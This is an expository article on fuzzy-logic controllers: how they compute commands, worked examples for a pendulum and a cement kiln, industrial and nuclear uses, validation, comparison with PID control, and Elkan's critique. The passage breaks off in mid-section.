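# Fuzzy-logic expert systems in high-stakes control: what they can do, how they are validated, and what changes when the controller is learned

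## How fuzzy rules produce a control action

A fuzzy controller is a computer program that runs a machine or process using if-then rules written in ordinary words, such as "if the temperature is high and rising, close the valve a little". Engineers mostly use one when experienced operators know how to run the equipment but nobody has a mathematical model good enough to calculate the right action. The underlying mathematics dates from 1965, and the first machine controlled this way was a small steam engine in a London laboratory about nine years later.

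Control engineers call the system being controlled the plant. It may be a boiler, an aircraft or a patient's blood sugar. Sensors measure the plant, the controller turns the measurements into a command, and an actuator (such as a valve, heater or motor) carries it out. The command changes the plant, which changes the next measurement, so the controller and plant form a closed loop. A reviewer therefore can't judge a controller by looking at its commands one at a time. A command that looks sensible by itself can make a slow plant oscillate if the controller repeats it every few seconds. Most controllers in this field use the error, which is the difference between the desired value (the set-point) and the measured one, and how fast the error is changing.

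Fuzzy controllers are a kind of expert system, a program that holds a human specialist's working knowledge, usually as rules, and applies it to new cases. MYCIN, a well-known early expert system, advised doctors on infections and, when a doctor asked "why?", showed the rule behind a question or conclusion. Gaines and Shaw (1985), in *From Fuzzy Logic to Expert Systems*, treat this ability to account for a conclusion as essential to expert systems. They count the first fuzzy controllers as expert systems, though their builders did not yet know the concept. The large difference for safety is that a fuzzy controller takes measurements and sends a command straight to an actuator, usually with nobody in between, whereas a doctor could ignore MYCIN's advice.

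People were passing on skills through vague rules long before computers. Gaines and Shaw reproduce part of a training manual for lime-kiln operators, including the rule to increase the fan speed and the fuel rate when the burning-zone temperature is "slightly low". People manage well enough with "slightly low", but a program needs a number for it.

### Fuzzy sets and membership functions

The crude way to define "hot" numerically is to set a limit, so that a brake counts as hot at 90 degrees or above and warm below that. A controller built on such limits switches abruptly from one action to another when the temperature rises from 89.9 to 90.1 degrees, which makes it poorly suited to braking a car.

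Zadeh (1965), in *Fuzzy Sets*, replaced the limit with a curve. Things belong to a fuzzy set to a degree between 0 and 1, and the set's membership function is the curve that gives this degree for each input value. In one of his examples, the set of numbers "much greater than 1", the number 5 belongs to degree 0.01, 10 to degree 0.2, 100 to degree 0.95 and 500 to degree 1. Zadeh called such a description "precise, albeit subjective". Another person might well draw a different curve, but any given curve always returns the same degree for the same number.

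Rules usually join several conditions, so the words "and", "or" and "not" need arithmetic definitions too. Zadeh took the smaller of the two degrees for "and", took the larger for "or", and subtracted the degree from 1 for "not". He also defined a product of fuzzy sets, and some designers multiply the degrees for "and" instead. If a boiler's pressure is high to degree 0.8 and rising to degree 0.3, then "high and rising" holds to degree 0.3 using the smaller degree and 0.24 using the product. Either method works, but the designer has to choose one and record the choice.

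### From words to a working controller

Fuzzy rules came eight years after fuzzy sets, in Zadeh's *Outline of a New Approach to the Analysis of Complex Systems* (1973). Zadeh argued that as a system becomes more complex, people lose the ability to make statements about it that are both precise and relevant. He proposed describing such systems with linguistic variables, whose values are words (a height can be "tall" or "not very tall"), and with statements of the form "if A then B", where A and B are fuzzy sets. He had in mind applications mainly in economics, medicine, psychology and other fields dominated by people or living things, rather than in machines.

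Mamdani and Assilian, at Queen Mary College in London, arrived at fuzzy control somewhat by accident. They were studying learning controllers and wanted one to learn to run a real steam engine. According to Gaines and Shaw, it failed to learn before the engine ran out of water. So they gave it a set of verbal rules to start from, which they translated into numbers with Zadeh's method. The rules ran the engine very well on their own, and further learning only produced worse strategies. *Application of fuzzy algorithms for control of simple dynamic plant* (Mamdani, 1974) first described the scheme. The better-known account is *An Experiment in Linguistic Synthesis with a Fuzzy Logic Controller* (1975, reprinted 1999), in which Mamdani and Assilian found the verbal strategy "far better than expected".

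*Artificial Intelligence in the Control of Real Dynamic Systems*, Assilian's doctoral thesis, describes the controller in detail. Every ten seconds, the controller read the error in boiler pressure, the error in engine speed, and the change in each, then computed a change of heat and a change of throttle. Assilian wrote 22 rules, half for the heater and half for the throttle, by asking himself what he would do at the controls. On the first runs, the pressure reached the set-point but then fluctuated around it.

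Assilian traced the problem using a log, kept by a part of his program he called the monitor, of the rules that had contributed to each action. He found fault with three heater rules, chiefly one that left the heat unchanged when the pressure was just above or just below the set-point and moving slowly or not at all. This rule also applied when the pressure was drifting slowly away from the set-point, so nothing corrected the drift until the pressure was no longer close to the set-point. Assilian narrowed this rule, strengthened the other two, added four new heater rules and deleted two throttle rules, which left him with 24 rules. After that he found it hard to choose between the fuzzy controller and the conventional digital one he had built for comparison.

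This is modest evidence of performance, because the test used one small engine and the same man wrote the rules, tuned them and compared the results. The way he found the fault is more persuasive. He traced the bad behaviour to a particular sentence in the rules, saw what was wrong with it, and rewrote it.

### Mamdani and Takagi-Sugeno systems

In Assilian's rules the conclusion is a fuzzy set, such as "a big negative change of heat". Systems of this type are called Mamdani systems. For each rule, the program calculates the degree to which the conditions hold and cuts off the top of the conclusion's membership function at that height. It then overlays the cut shapes to form an outline that covers many possible commands. A heater can take only one command, so a last step, called defuzzification, reduces the outline to a single number. A common choice is the centroid, the horizontal position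 of the outline's centre of mass. Assilian used the command at the highest peak, or the midpoint if the top was flat.

Takagi and Sugeno published an alternative in 1985. In a Takagi-Sugeno system each conclusion is a number or a simple formula of the inputs, and the output is an average of those conclusions, weighted by the degrees to which the rules hold. Tzafestas (1994), in *Fuzzy systems and fuzzy expert control*, works through a case with three rules and the inputs $x_1 = 12$ and $x_2 = 5$. The first rule has the conclusion $x_1 + x_2$, which is 17, and holds to degree 0.25. The second has $2x_1$, or 24, and holds to degree 0.2. The third has $3x_2$, or 15, and holds to degree 0.375. The output is

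$$y = \frac{0.25 \times 17 + 0.2 \times 24 + 0.375 \times 15}{0.25 + 0.2 + 0.375} \approx 17.8.$$

An operator will probably find "a big negative change of heat" easier to discuss than $2x_1$, but an engineer who wants to prove something about the controller will prefer formulas, because they don't require cutting and overlaying outlines. In practice the two types are not sharply separated, as the next example shows.

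### A pendulum worked through by hand

An inverted pendulum is a rod on a pivot at its lower end. It falls over unless something keeps pushing it upright, and control engineers have long used it as a test case. Arnett, Cook and colleagues, in *Fuzzy Logic Controller Stability Analysis Using a Satisfiability Modulo Theories Approach*, built a fuzzy controller for a simulated one, 1 metre long with a mass of 1 kilogram. With $\theta$ for the angle from upright and $T$ for the torque at the pivot, its motion follows

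$$\tfrac{1}{3} m L^2 \ddot{\theta} - m g \tfrac{L}{2} \sin\theta = T,$$

where $m$ is the mass, $L$ the length and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity. The set-point is upright, so the error $e$ is $-\theta$, and a positive torque reduces a positive error.

The controller has two inputs, the error and the error rate, both scaled to the range from -1 to 1. Seven fuzzy sets cover each range. Six of them have names made of a sign (N for negative, P for positive) and a size (B for big, M for medium, S for small), so that NM means "negative medium". The seventh, ZE, is zero. Seven times seven combinations give 49 rules, and this is the full rule base:

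| Error rate ↓ / Error → | NB | NM | NS | ZE | PS | PM | PB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **PB** | ZE | PS | PM | PM | PB | PB | PB |
| **PM** | NS | ZE | PS | PM | PM | PB | PB |
| **PS** | NM | NS | ZE | PS | PM | PM | PB |
| **ZE** | NM | NM | NS | ZE | PS | PM | PM |
| **NS** | NB | NM | NM | NS | ZE | PS | PM |
| **NM** | NB | NB | NM | NM | NS | ZE | PS |
| **NB** | NB | NB | NB | NM | NM | NS | ZE |

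For instance, the entry in row NS and column PM means "if the error is positive medium and the error rate is negative small, apply a positive small torque".

Each membership function is a triangle that reaches 1 at its own centre and falls to 0 at the centres of its neighbours. Arnett and colleagues tuned the positions of their triangles. The calculation below spaces them evenly instead, so it illustrates the method but does not reproduce the paper's numbers. The centres lie at -1, -2/3, -1/3, 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and a value $x$ belongs to the set with centre $c$ to degree $1 - 3|x - c|$, or 0 where that would be negative.

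Suppose the error is 0.5 and the error rate is -0.2. On the paper's scale, the rod leans about 3.6 degrees and is already on its way back. An error of 0.5 lies halfway between the centres of PS and PM, so it belongs to each to degree 0.5. An error rate of -0.2 belongs to NS to degree 0.6 and to ZE to degree 0.4. Each input belongs to only two sets, so four of the 49 rules are active.

Arnett and colleagues multiply the degrees for "and", and for defuzzification they use a weighted average:

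$$y = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j \mu_i \, \mu_j \, U_{ij}}{\sum_i \sum_j \mu_i \, \mu_j}.$$

Here $\mu_i$ and $\mu_j$ are the degrees of membership of the two inputs, and $U_{ij}$ is the centre of the output set that the table gives for that pair. The degrees for each input add up to 1 because neighbouring triangles overlap exactly, so the denominator is also 1.

| Error | Error rate | Conclusion | Weight | Centre of conclusion | Contribution |
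|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PS | NS | ZE | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| PM | NS | PS | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 | 1/3 | 0.100 |
| PS | ZE | PS | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 | 1/3 | 0.067 |
| PM | ZE | PM | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 | 2/3 | 0.133 |

The contributions add up to 0.30, which a fixed factor converts to a torque. It makes sense that this output is smaller than it would be at the same lean if the rod were stationary (0.50) or still falling at the same speed (0.60).

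Arnett and colleagues call their controller Mamdani-type, and its conclusions do carry the names of fuzzy sets. But the formula uses only the centre of each output set, so the calculation is the same as in a Takagi-Sugeno system whose conclusions are plain numbers. With the same 49 rules and the same two inputs, using the smaller degree for "and", cutting and overlaying the output triangles, and taking the centroid gives 0.31, close to the formula's result. Using Assilian's peak instead of the centroid gives 0.17. To know what the controller will do, a reviewer therefore needs the membership functions, the arithmetic for "and" and the method of defuzzification as well as the rule table.

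### Same inputs, same output

The calculation is deterministic and depends only on the current inputs, so an error of 0.5 and an error rate of -0.2 always give 0.30. A word like "medium" is no longer vague once the designer has drawn its triangle. Zadeh made much the same point in 1973, when he described the theory as quite precise and said the imprecision lay in how people apply it to real problems.

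Once the rules have been defined, they can be replaced by formulas that give the same output. Whenever the error $e$ is between 1/3 and 2/3 and the error rate $\dot{e}$ is between -1/3 and 0, the same four rules are active, and the weighted average simplifies to $y = e + \dot{e}$. For example, an error of 0.5 and an error rate of -0.2 give an output of 0.30. A region like this, where the same rules are active and one formula gives the output, is called a cell. In the cell next to it, where the error rate is between 0 and 1/3, the formula is $y = e + 2\dot{e} - 3e\dot{e}$. The controller consists of 36 such cells, and its output does not jump at the borders between them. Arnett and colleagues relied on this structure when they attempted proofs about the controller.

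A fuzzy controller is deterministic only while its rule base stays fixed. Gaines and Shaw recount that Mamdani and two other colleagues later gave the steam-engine controller a second layer of rules that changed the first layer in response to the controller's performance. Such a controller can produce different outputs from the same measurements on different days. Even with fixed rules, sensor noise means that two situations that look alike to an operator may not give the program identical inputs.

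An engineer can trace an output back to the rules that produced it without special tools. If 0.30 seems too weak, only four rules can be responsible, because the other 45 have a weight of zero. One of the four is the rule with the conclusion ZE, which adds nothing to the sum but lowers the average because it holds 0.3 of the total weight. Changing the entry for a positive medium error and a zero error rate from PM to PB raises the output from 0.30 to 0.37 and changes no commands outside the four cells that meet at that entry.

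A trace of this kind shows which rules produced a command, but not whether those rules are good or whether a person thought of them. Arnett and colleagues, for example, developed their fuzzy system using both expert knowledge and a genetic algorithm, which searches by randomly varying candidate solutions and keeping the better ones. The finished table is equally readable whether its rules came from experts or from a search, but there may be nobody to ask why a rule found by search is there.

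### A degree of membership is not a probability

A membership degree is a number between 0 and 1 that describes how well a term such as "large" fits a value. People who review fuzzy systems for the first time often read it as a probability. Zadeh warned against this in 1965, calling the notion of a fuzzy set "completely nonstatistical". Assilian's thesis illustrates the difference with two uses of 0.7. An engine may have a probability of 0.7 of passing from one state to another after a given action, in which case the outcome is uncertain until it is observed. A state may also belong to degree 0.7 to the set of states with a large pressure error. Here the pressure has already been measured, so no uncertainty remains, and 0.7 describes how well "large" fits the error.

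Degrees of membership, unlike the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes, can also add up to more than 1. On Assilian's scale for the pressure error, which runs to +6, the value +5 is "positive medium" to degree 0.7 and "positive big" to degree 0.8, for a total of 1.5. In the pendulum example, the degrees add up to 1 only because of how the triangles overlap.

In MYCIN, 0.7 had yet another meaning, the strength of the evidence for a tentative conclusion. One rule concluded with "suggestive evidence (0.7)" that an organism was bacteroides, a kind of bacterium.

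Mistaking membership degrees or rule weights for probabilities can do harm in a safety review. A temperature that belongs to the set "dangerously hot" to degree 0.2 does not imply a 20 per cent chance of an accident, and a rule with a weight of 0.3 does not have a 30 per cent chance of being right. A controller's failure rate cannot be calculated from membership degrees, so an estimate of it has to come from elsewhere.

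### Verification, validation and high stakes

Control is high-stakes when a wrong or missing command can kill or injure people or cause irreversible damage. A steam engine on a laboratory bench hardly qualifies, though a boiler under pressure comes closer. Flight control clearly qualifies. Arnett and colleagues use it as their example of a system that has to work as expected in all possible circumstances, and they point out that simulating a selection of cases cannot guarantee this.

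Verification means checking that a system meets its written specification. The pendulum's specification might require a positive torque whenever the error and the error rate are both positive, which an engineer can check against the rule table and the formulas without building a pendulum. Validation means checking that the system does what people need it to do in the real setting. The engineer has to consider what the equation of motion leaves out, such as friction in the pivot or a delay in the sensor, and whether the specification asked for the right behaviour.

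Assilian's troublesome heater rule would have passed the first check and failed the second. The program carried out the rule exactly as he had written it, but the rule was wrong, and this became clear only when the program ran on the real engine.

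## Where fuzzy control has been used and what the record shows

Fuzzy rules were in use outside the laboratory within a few years of Assilian's steam engine. They have since run cement kilns, subway trains, car gearboxes and insulin pumps, and nuclear engineers have tried them on research reactors. Cement kilns have the longest and best-documented history, but even there, most of the figures come from the company that sold the controller or from a customer who had just bought it.

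### Cement kilns

A rotary kiln is a long, slightly sloping steel tube (Tzafestas gives about 130 metres) that turns once or twice a minute. Limestone, clay and sand enter at the upper end and take three to four hours to move down towards a burner, whose heat turns them into clinker, the raw material of cement. Too little heat leaves some of the lime uncombined ("free lime"), and too much wastes fuel and wears out the brick lining.

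*Kiln Control* (UNIDO, 1980) explains why kilns are hard to automate. An engineer at F.L. Smidth, the Danish company that developed the first fuzzy kiln controllers, wrote it for a United Nations seminar in Beijing. Instruments could not reach the burning zone directly, the clinker showed its condition only after a long delay, and a mathematical model of the kiln was very complex. Operators relied on indirect signs, such as the torque needed to turn the kiln, which rises as the burning zone gets hotter.

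Ostergaard and Gadeberg (1990), in *Method of controlling a rotary kiln during start-up*, an F.L. Smidth patent, write that engineers tried to base computer control on mathematical models from the mid-1960s onwards but never produced a system good enough to sell. In the 1970s, F.L. Smidth turned to the operators' own rules instead. The first kiln came under fuzzy control in 1976 or 1978, depending on the account, and sales began in 1980.

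The Beijing paper works through a simplified controller with two inputs and nine rules for the fuel:

| Free lime ↓ / Torque → | Increasing | Constant | Dropping |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High** | no change | small increase | large increase |
| **OK** | small reduction | no change | small increase |
| **Low** | large reduction | small reduction | no change |

A small change is 150 litres of fuel an hour and a large one is 300. In the paper's example, free lime is high to degree 0.85 and OK to degree 0.07, while torque is constant to degree 0.75 and dropping to degree 0.08. The program takes the smaller degree for each pair, multiplies it by the change in that box of the table, and adds up the results:

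$$0.75 \times 150 + 0.08 \times 300 + 0.07 \times 0 + 0.07 \times 150 = 147.$$

The kiln therefore gets about 147 more litres of fuel an hour (148 in the paper, which rounds each term first). The computer reads its instruments every ten seconds but evaluates the situation only every ten minutes. It makes corrections even less often, so an operator has plenty of time to notice a bad correction.

The same paper warns that torque can also drop quickly because the material in the burning zone has melted, which these nine rules do not account for. If the last free-lime reading was OK, the table then calls for more fuel in a zone that is already too hot. Experienced operators know to distrust the torque reading when a kiln is upset, but the simplified table did not include that knowledge.

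Working controllers were larger. Tzafestas describes one for which Jensen wrote 75 rules and Ostergaard cut them to 13, although the dates Tzafestas gives put the shorter version first. The 13 rules used the load on the kiln's motor, the trend in that load and the free lime to determine how the burning-zone temperature should change. A conventional proportional-integral (PI) controller, whose command depends on the present error and the accumulated past error, set the coal feed to hold the oxygen in the exhaust gas at a target. The fuzzy layer changed that target and adjusted the exhaust fan's damper. The system in the 1990 patent took nine measurements and adjusted the raw material feed, kiln speed, exhaust fan and fuel.

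The fuzzy rules replaced the operator's routine adjustments and left the conventional controllers in place. The F.L. Smidth engineer said in Beijing that a few kilns had run this way experimentally, and that the computer was "certainly not any better" than an experienced operator, though it took over much of the dull routine. He was selling the system and had little reason to understate its performance, so this is one of the more believable statements in the record. Fourteen years later, Tzafestas wrote that fuzzy control did better than human operators and saved fuel, but he gave no figures.

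Ostergaard and Gadeberg put the time under automatic control at 85 to 90 per cent. This is a manufacturer's figure for steady running, and it measures how much of the time operators left the controller switched on, not how well the kiln ran. For most of the 1980s, before the method in the patent, operators started the kiln by hand and usually handed over to the controller at 70 to 100 per cent of normal load. Ostergaard and Gadeberg describe start-up as a period of considerable risk of damage to the kiln.

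*Automatic Kiln Control at Oregon Portland Cement Company's Durkee Plant* (Sheridan and Skjøth, 1984) reports a customer's results. The company installed the system on a 1,500-ton-a-day kiln in March and April 1982, and the system appeared to cut fuel use by 3 to 4 per cent over the first six months. There were also signs that the kiln used up to 50 per cent less brick. These are the plant's own figures, with no second kiln for comparison. The new system also relied on a correlation between the nitric oxide in the exhaust and the density of the clinker, so part of the saving may have come from better measurement rather than the rules.

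A British competitor, LINKMAN, had similar commercial success, apparently without emphasizing fuzzy sets. *ABB‐LINKMAN CLASSIC CONTROLS CEMENT KILN LIKE AN EXPERT* (Haspel, 1992) describes the product, which grew out of work at the cement company Blue Circle, as "rule- and knowledge-based". Haspel counts 42 plants using it and claims substantial fuel savings, though this is again the supplier's account. Its success fits the argument in *The Paradoxical Success of Fuzzy Logic* (Elkan, Berenji and colleagues, 1994) that small, tunable rule bases matter more than fuzzy logic itself.

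Fuzzy control of kilns has also remained in use despite competition from model-predictive control, which uses a mathematical model to forecast the effects of possible commands and picks the best one. In 2001 the German company Powitec combined model-predictive control with machine learning and ran a kiln for more than 24 hours without anyone intervening, and larger suppliers soon followed. But according to *high level control in cement production*, a 2020 article in the trade magazine World Cement, many companies have since gone back to fuzzy control because it is more robust. They still use the predictive models to estimate quantities that no instrument measures directly. The article is the best recent sign that fuzzy control is still in industrial use, but it is a trade-press judgement, and published measurements from a named plant in 2025 or 2026 are hard to find.

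### Subway trains and gearboxes

The Namboku Line in Sendai, Japan, opened in July 1987 and was the first public railway to control its trains' speed with fuzzy logic. Yasunobu and Miyamoto, two engineers at Hitachi, had shown in simulations two years earlier that this could work. The controller handled acceleration, braking and stopping at stations, which drivers did on other lines.

People usually cite two benefits, smoother starts and stops and an energy saving of about 10 per cent. The energy figure traces to a 1989 magazine article and compares the controller with human drivers, not with a conventional automatic train controller. The usual accounts omit who measured the saving, over how many journeys, and how many rules the controller used. Until someone produces the measurements, the energy figure is best treated as a claim from the product's early publicity. The line began replacing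 its original trains in October 2024, so its continued operation does not prove that fuzzy rules still control the trains.

The evidence from automatic transmissions is even thinner. Elkan and colleagues cite the 1994 Honda Accord, which had a fuzzy controller in its gearbox, to show that a manufacturer could use fuzzy logic and avoid the word. The sales brochures called it "grade logic". Grade means the slope of the road, so the rules presumably helped to choose a gear on hills. Elkan and colleagues give no rule count or measured improvement for the car, though they say that fuzzy controllers in use at the time typically had fewer than 100 rules and often fewer than 20. The Accord shows that a large carmaker trusted the method enough to sell it, but it provides little evidence of how often the controller chose the wrong gear.

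### The BR1 research reactor

The BR1 reactor at the Belgian Nuclear Research Centre in Mol sounds like the strongest precedent for high-stakes use of fuzzy control. It is air-cooled and can produce 4 megawatts of heat, but usually runs at 0.7. Its operators regulate the power by moving rods that absorb neutrons. The A-rod is for fine adjustments, and eight C-rods, which move together, are for coarse ones. The existing controller moved the two kinds separately.

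Ruan (1997), in *Fuzzy Logic in Nuclear Engineering*, describes a fuzzy controller that could move the A-rod and the C-rods at the same time. The project had started two years earlier, and the rules came from the operators' experience and from records of their actions. The inputs were the difference between actual and desired power, with seven fuzzy sets, and the position of the A-rod, with five. Each of the 35 combinations had a command for both kinds of rod. For example, if the power is far too high and the A-rod is in the middle of its range, the A-rod moves in a long way and the C-rods stay still. Once the A-rod has reached its limit, the C-rods move in instead.

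These rules covered only steady operation, when the operators were correcting differences of less than 1 per cent of power. Ruan, who worked at the centre, calls the controller "already a significant improvement" because it could move both kinds of rod together, but he gives no measurements. He writes that the rule base still needed closed-loop testing to validate it in detail. He also mentions experiments that suggested fuzzy control could replace the control-room operators, a bold conclusion to draw before that validation.

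Because experiments on a reactor are slow and difficult, the team also built a water tank with two adjustable valves to try out control methods. Ruan shows the water level moving quickly from 15 to 25 centimetres and back with no overshoot, and says that earlier attempts had been either fast with a large overshoot or slow with none. He says this was the best result of all the tests, so a reviewer would also need to see the ordinary runs. Results from a water tank are also limited evidence of how a controller would perform on a reactor.

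Ruan reports two more encouraging cases secondhand. At Fugen, a 165-megawatt Japanese power reactor, a fuzzy controller held the water level in the steam drum better than a PI controller had. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a rule-based controller with some fuzzy logic regulated the power of a 5-megawatt research reactor. The advice from the MIT work was to use rules alongside conventional controllers, as a backup and to explain automatic actions to operators. None of this evidence supports entrusting a reactor's safety to fuzzy rules.

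### What stood between the rules and an accident

Whether these controllers were ever responsible for safety depends on what else could stop the plant. Dangerous plants commonly have a trip system, a separate set of sensors and switches that shuts the plant down when a measurement crosses a fixed limit, whatever the controller is doing. If a kiln or reactor has one, its good safety record is at least partly due to the trip system.

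The published accounts give disappointingly little information about protection independent of the fuzzy controller. The Beijing paper on kilns describes conventional control loops and an operator, but no trip system. Ruan describes only how BR1's power is regulated. The reactor presumably had an independent means of shutdown, but his paper doesn't show whether the fuzzy controller shared any sensors or wiring with it. Ruan also mentions a design by Schildt for nuclear plants that builds a monitoring function and a watchdog (usually a timer that reacts when a program stops responding) into the fuzzy controller. These can help with some faults, but because they are inside the controller, they can fail along with it. The accounts above don't establish whether the Sendai trains or the Honda gearbox had independent protection.

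*Fuzzy Supervisory Control* (Jantzen, 1998), which draws on work by Ostergaard, gives the clearest description of the arrangement in process plants. In the original kiln design, the fuzzy layer adjusted the set-points of conventional controllers that kept running, and the operator decided whether to use it or work by hand. The conventional controllers and the manual option are real safeguards in a slow process. Unlike a trip system, though, they rely on a person noticing trouble in time, and a conventional controller will drive the process toward a bad set-point as readily as a good one.

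Jantzen also explains how F.L. Smidth's later controller weighed conflicting goals. Each goal has a deviation $e_i$ between -1 and 1, where 0 means that the kiln fully meets it, and a weight

$$w_i = 1 - |e_i|.$$

The program multiplies the commands serving each goal by the weights of all the goals ranked above it. Suppose saving fuel ranks below stability and clinker quality. If stability is off by 0.5 and quality by 0.2, their weights are 0.5 and 0.8, so the fuel-saving commands act at 0.5 × 0.8, or 40 per cent of full strength. Jantzen lists the typical goals for a kiln as stable operation, good clinker, high production, complete combustion and low fuel consumption. He presumes that safety comes first for any plant but does not list it as a separate goal.

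Jantzen's longer example, the shutdown of an experimental distillation column, includes supervision tables with an entry for checking safety limits. In both steps he fills in, that entry is "None". The column may well have had protection elsewhere, and Jantzen was illustrating a design method rather than making a case for safety. Still, anyone citing his design as a precedent would have to find out what protection the column had.

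Better control can also reduce a plant's safety margin. Jantzen points out that a plant that fluctuates less can run at a higher production level and closer to its limits for safe operation. A smaller deviation caused by a controller fault can then do harm.

### Fuzzy control against conventional control

The usual competitor is the PID controller (proportional-integral-derivative), which adds a third term to the PI controller in the kiln:

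$$u = K_P\, e + K_I \int e \, dt + K_D\, \dot{e}.$$

The command $u$ depends on the present error $e$, its accumulated past and how fast it is changing, and tuning the controller means choosing the three gains $K_P$, $K_I$ and $K_D$. Without the integral term, and with the other two gains set to 1, this is the formula $y = e + \dot{e}$ that the pendulum controller used in one of its cells. A fuzzy controller of that kind closely resembles a PID controller whose gains change from one region to the next. Changing the gains can help a great deal if the plant behaves differently in different regions, but has less advantage over a well-tuned PID controller if the plant behaves much the same everywhere.

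Control engineers have objected that many early comparisons used poorly tuned PID controllers. A comparison that Tzafestas reports from his work with Papanikolopoulos shows the problem. They simulated three plants, each with a PID controller tuned by the Ziegler-Nichols recipe, in which the engineer raises the proportional gain until the loop oscillates steadily, sets it to 0.6 of that value and calculates the other two settings from the period of the oscillation. They then used a table of fuzzy rules to correct the settings. This reduced the overshoot after a set-point jump from 15 to 1 per cent on the first plant, from 14 to 2 per cent on the second and from 17 per cent to nearly zero on the third. The rise time also fell, from 0.175 to 0.1 seconds on the first plant and from 0.6 to 0.55 seconds on the second.

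These improvements are large, but the baseline was weak. Engineers generally treat Ziegler-Nichols settings as a starting point because they tend to overshoot. The fuzzy correction had three scaling constants that differed between the first two plants, so it appears to have been individually adjusted in a way the PID controller was not. Adjusting the PID gains with the same effort would probably have removed much of the overshoot as well.

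In another of his examples, a more demanding one from Van Nauta Lemke and De-zhao, fuzzy rules adjusted the gains of a PID controller while it controlled a simple model of a process with a delay, roughly like a kiln. The initial gains were for a process with a time constant (a measure of how slowly it responds) of 1 second. When the time constant was 3.5 or 4.5 seconds, a conventional PID controller did much worse than the one with the fuzzy supervisor. If the conventional controller kept its initial gains, as seems likely, the result shows that retuning helps when a process slows down, but not that the retuning has to be fuzzy.

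A fair test would give both controllers the same sensors, actuator limits and tuning time, then subject them to disturbances that neither designer had seen. Assilian's comparison of two controllers on one steam engine, which had no clear winner, came closer to this than most later work. The Fugen result comes from a real power plant, but Ruan's summary includes no numbers and doesn't describe how the PI controller was tuned. For model-predictive control, the only evidence is the cement industry's partial return to fuzzy rules. This suggests that plants found fuzzy rules easier to keep working, but it doesn't show which method controls a kiln better.

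The fairest baseline for the kilns may be a human operator rather than a PID controller. *Industrial linguistic control*, an account of prototypes in the Greek cement industry, reports good results on a precalciner furnace and a mill separator that only human operators had been able to control before. Each prototype had three inputs and two or three outputs. Successes elsewhere were broadly similar, with a few measurements, a plant already running near its normal state, and operators who knew what to do and could put most of it into words. On such tasks, the record supports using fuzzy rules to do routine work about as well as a skilled operator, and more consistently from shift to shift. It gives no comparable support for using them in emergencies or on a plant that nobody yet knows how to run.

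## When fuzzy rules are the wrong tool

Before using fuzzy rules for a new task, an engineer can check whether it resembles tasks where such rules have worked. Fuzzy arithmetic can give wrong results if the inputs are uncertain evidence rather than measurements. With many inputs, the rule base can become too large for anyone to write or check. And if nobody knows how to run the plant, or nobody can put that knowledge into words, the engineer has no rules to write.

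### Elkan's theorem

Charles Elkan, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, made the best-known case against using fuzzy logic to weigh evidence. He published a first version in 1993. A longer version opens Elkan and colleagues (1994), followed by fifteen replies, including ones by Zadeh and Mamdani, and Elkan's response.

He starts with a theorem. Let $t(A)$ be the degree to which a statement $A$ is true. Zadeh's definitions of "and" ($\wedge$), "or" ($\vee$) and "not" ($\neg$) are

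$$t(A \wedge B) = \min\{t(A), t(B)\}, \quad t(A \vee B) = \max\{t(A), t(B)\}, \quad t(\neg A) = 1 - t(A).$$

Elkan's fourth assumption is that logically equivalent statements have the same degree of truth. The theorem depends on which statements count as equivalent, and he uses one pair to show this. Let $A$ be "the pressure is high" and $B$ be "the valve is open". Then $\neg(A \wedge \neg B)$ means "it is not the case that the pressure is high and the valve is not open", and $B \vee (\neg A \wedge \neg B)$ means "the valve is open, or the pressure is not high and the valve is not open". These are equivalent in ordinary two-valued logic because each is false exactly when the pressure is high and the valve is not open.

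Now suppose $t(A) = 1/4$ and $t(B) = 1/3$. Zadeh's definitions give

$$t(\neg(A \wedge \neg B)) = 1 - \min\{1/4,\ 2/3\} = 3/4,$$

$$t(B \vee (\neg A \wedge \neg B)) = \max\{1/3,\ \min\{3/4,\ 2/3\}\} = 2/3.$$

The same thing happens whenever $t(A) < t(B) < 1/2$, because the sentences then receive the values $1 - t(A)$ and $1 - t(B)$. Elkan repeats the calculation with $A$ and $B$ swapped or negated, and finds that the results always match only if $t(B) = t(A)$ or $t(B) = 1 - t(A)$. If the equivalence has to hold for every pair of statements, the system can use only one number and its complement, such as 0.3 and 0.7. If any statement is completely true, those two numbers are 1 and 0, and fuzzy logic reduces to ordinary logic.

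The proof is correct, but most of the replies reject its fourth assumption. Dubois, Prade and Smets write that nobody in the field had seriously proposed it in this strong form. Zadeh and Enrique Ruspini, a computer scientist at SRI International, point out that Elkan's equivalence implicitly uses the law of excluded middle, which says that "$B$ or not $B$" is always true. The second sentence of the equivalence multiplies out to $(B \vee \neg A) \wedge (B \vee \neg B)$, and the second bracket is that law. Fuzzy logic drops this law by design. If a man 1.75 metres tall is "tall" to degree 0.5, then he is "not tall" to degree 0.5, and "tall or not tall" holds only to degree 0.5.

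Elkan answers that engineers might use such an equivalence without noticing, for instance when they rewrite a set of rules to make it run faster. This worry is reasonable, but it doesn't apply to every rewriting. Hamid Berenji, of NASA's Ames Research Center, mentions rewriting "if A, then if B then C" as "if A and B then C". That change is harmless under Zadeh's definitions when "if A then B" means "not A or B".

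Merging two rules, however, can change the controller's output. Suppose one rule reduces the heat if the pressure is high and the valve is open, and another reduces it by the same amount if the pressure is high and the valve is not open. In ordinary logic, the two are equivalent to the single rule "if the pressure is high, reduce the heat". But suppose the pressure is high to degree 0.9 and the valve is open to degree 0.5. If "and" takes the smaller degree, each original rule holds to degree 0.5, while the merged rule holds to degree 0.9. A Mamdani system would then cut the conclusion's membership function at a different height and might send a different command. In a controller that multiplies degrees and adds the weights, as the pendulum controller does, the two rules contribute 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.9, so merging them changes nothing.

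So the theorem is a reason to check whether a person or software tool has simplified a fuzzy controller's rules using ordinary logic, but not reason to distrust a controller that evaluates its rules as written. Ruspini lists the laws that still hold under Zadeh's definitions, including double negation, the distributive laws and De Morgan's laws (for example, "not (A and B)" is the same as "not A or not B").

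### Combining uncertain evidence

Elkan's other argument is less famous but matters more when choosing a method. He imagines a program that recognizes watermelons, which he defines as melons that are red inside and green outside. The evidence that a certain melon is red inside has strength 0.5, and the evidence that it is green outside has strength 0.8. Fuzzy logic takes the smaller number, so the evidence that it is a watermelon has strength 0.5. Elkan says this is too low because the two colours reinforce each other.

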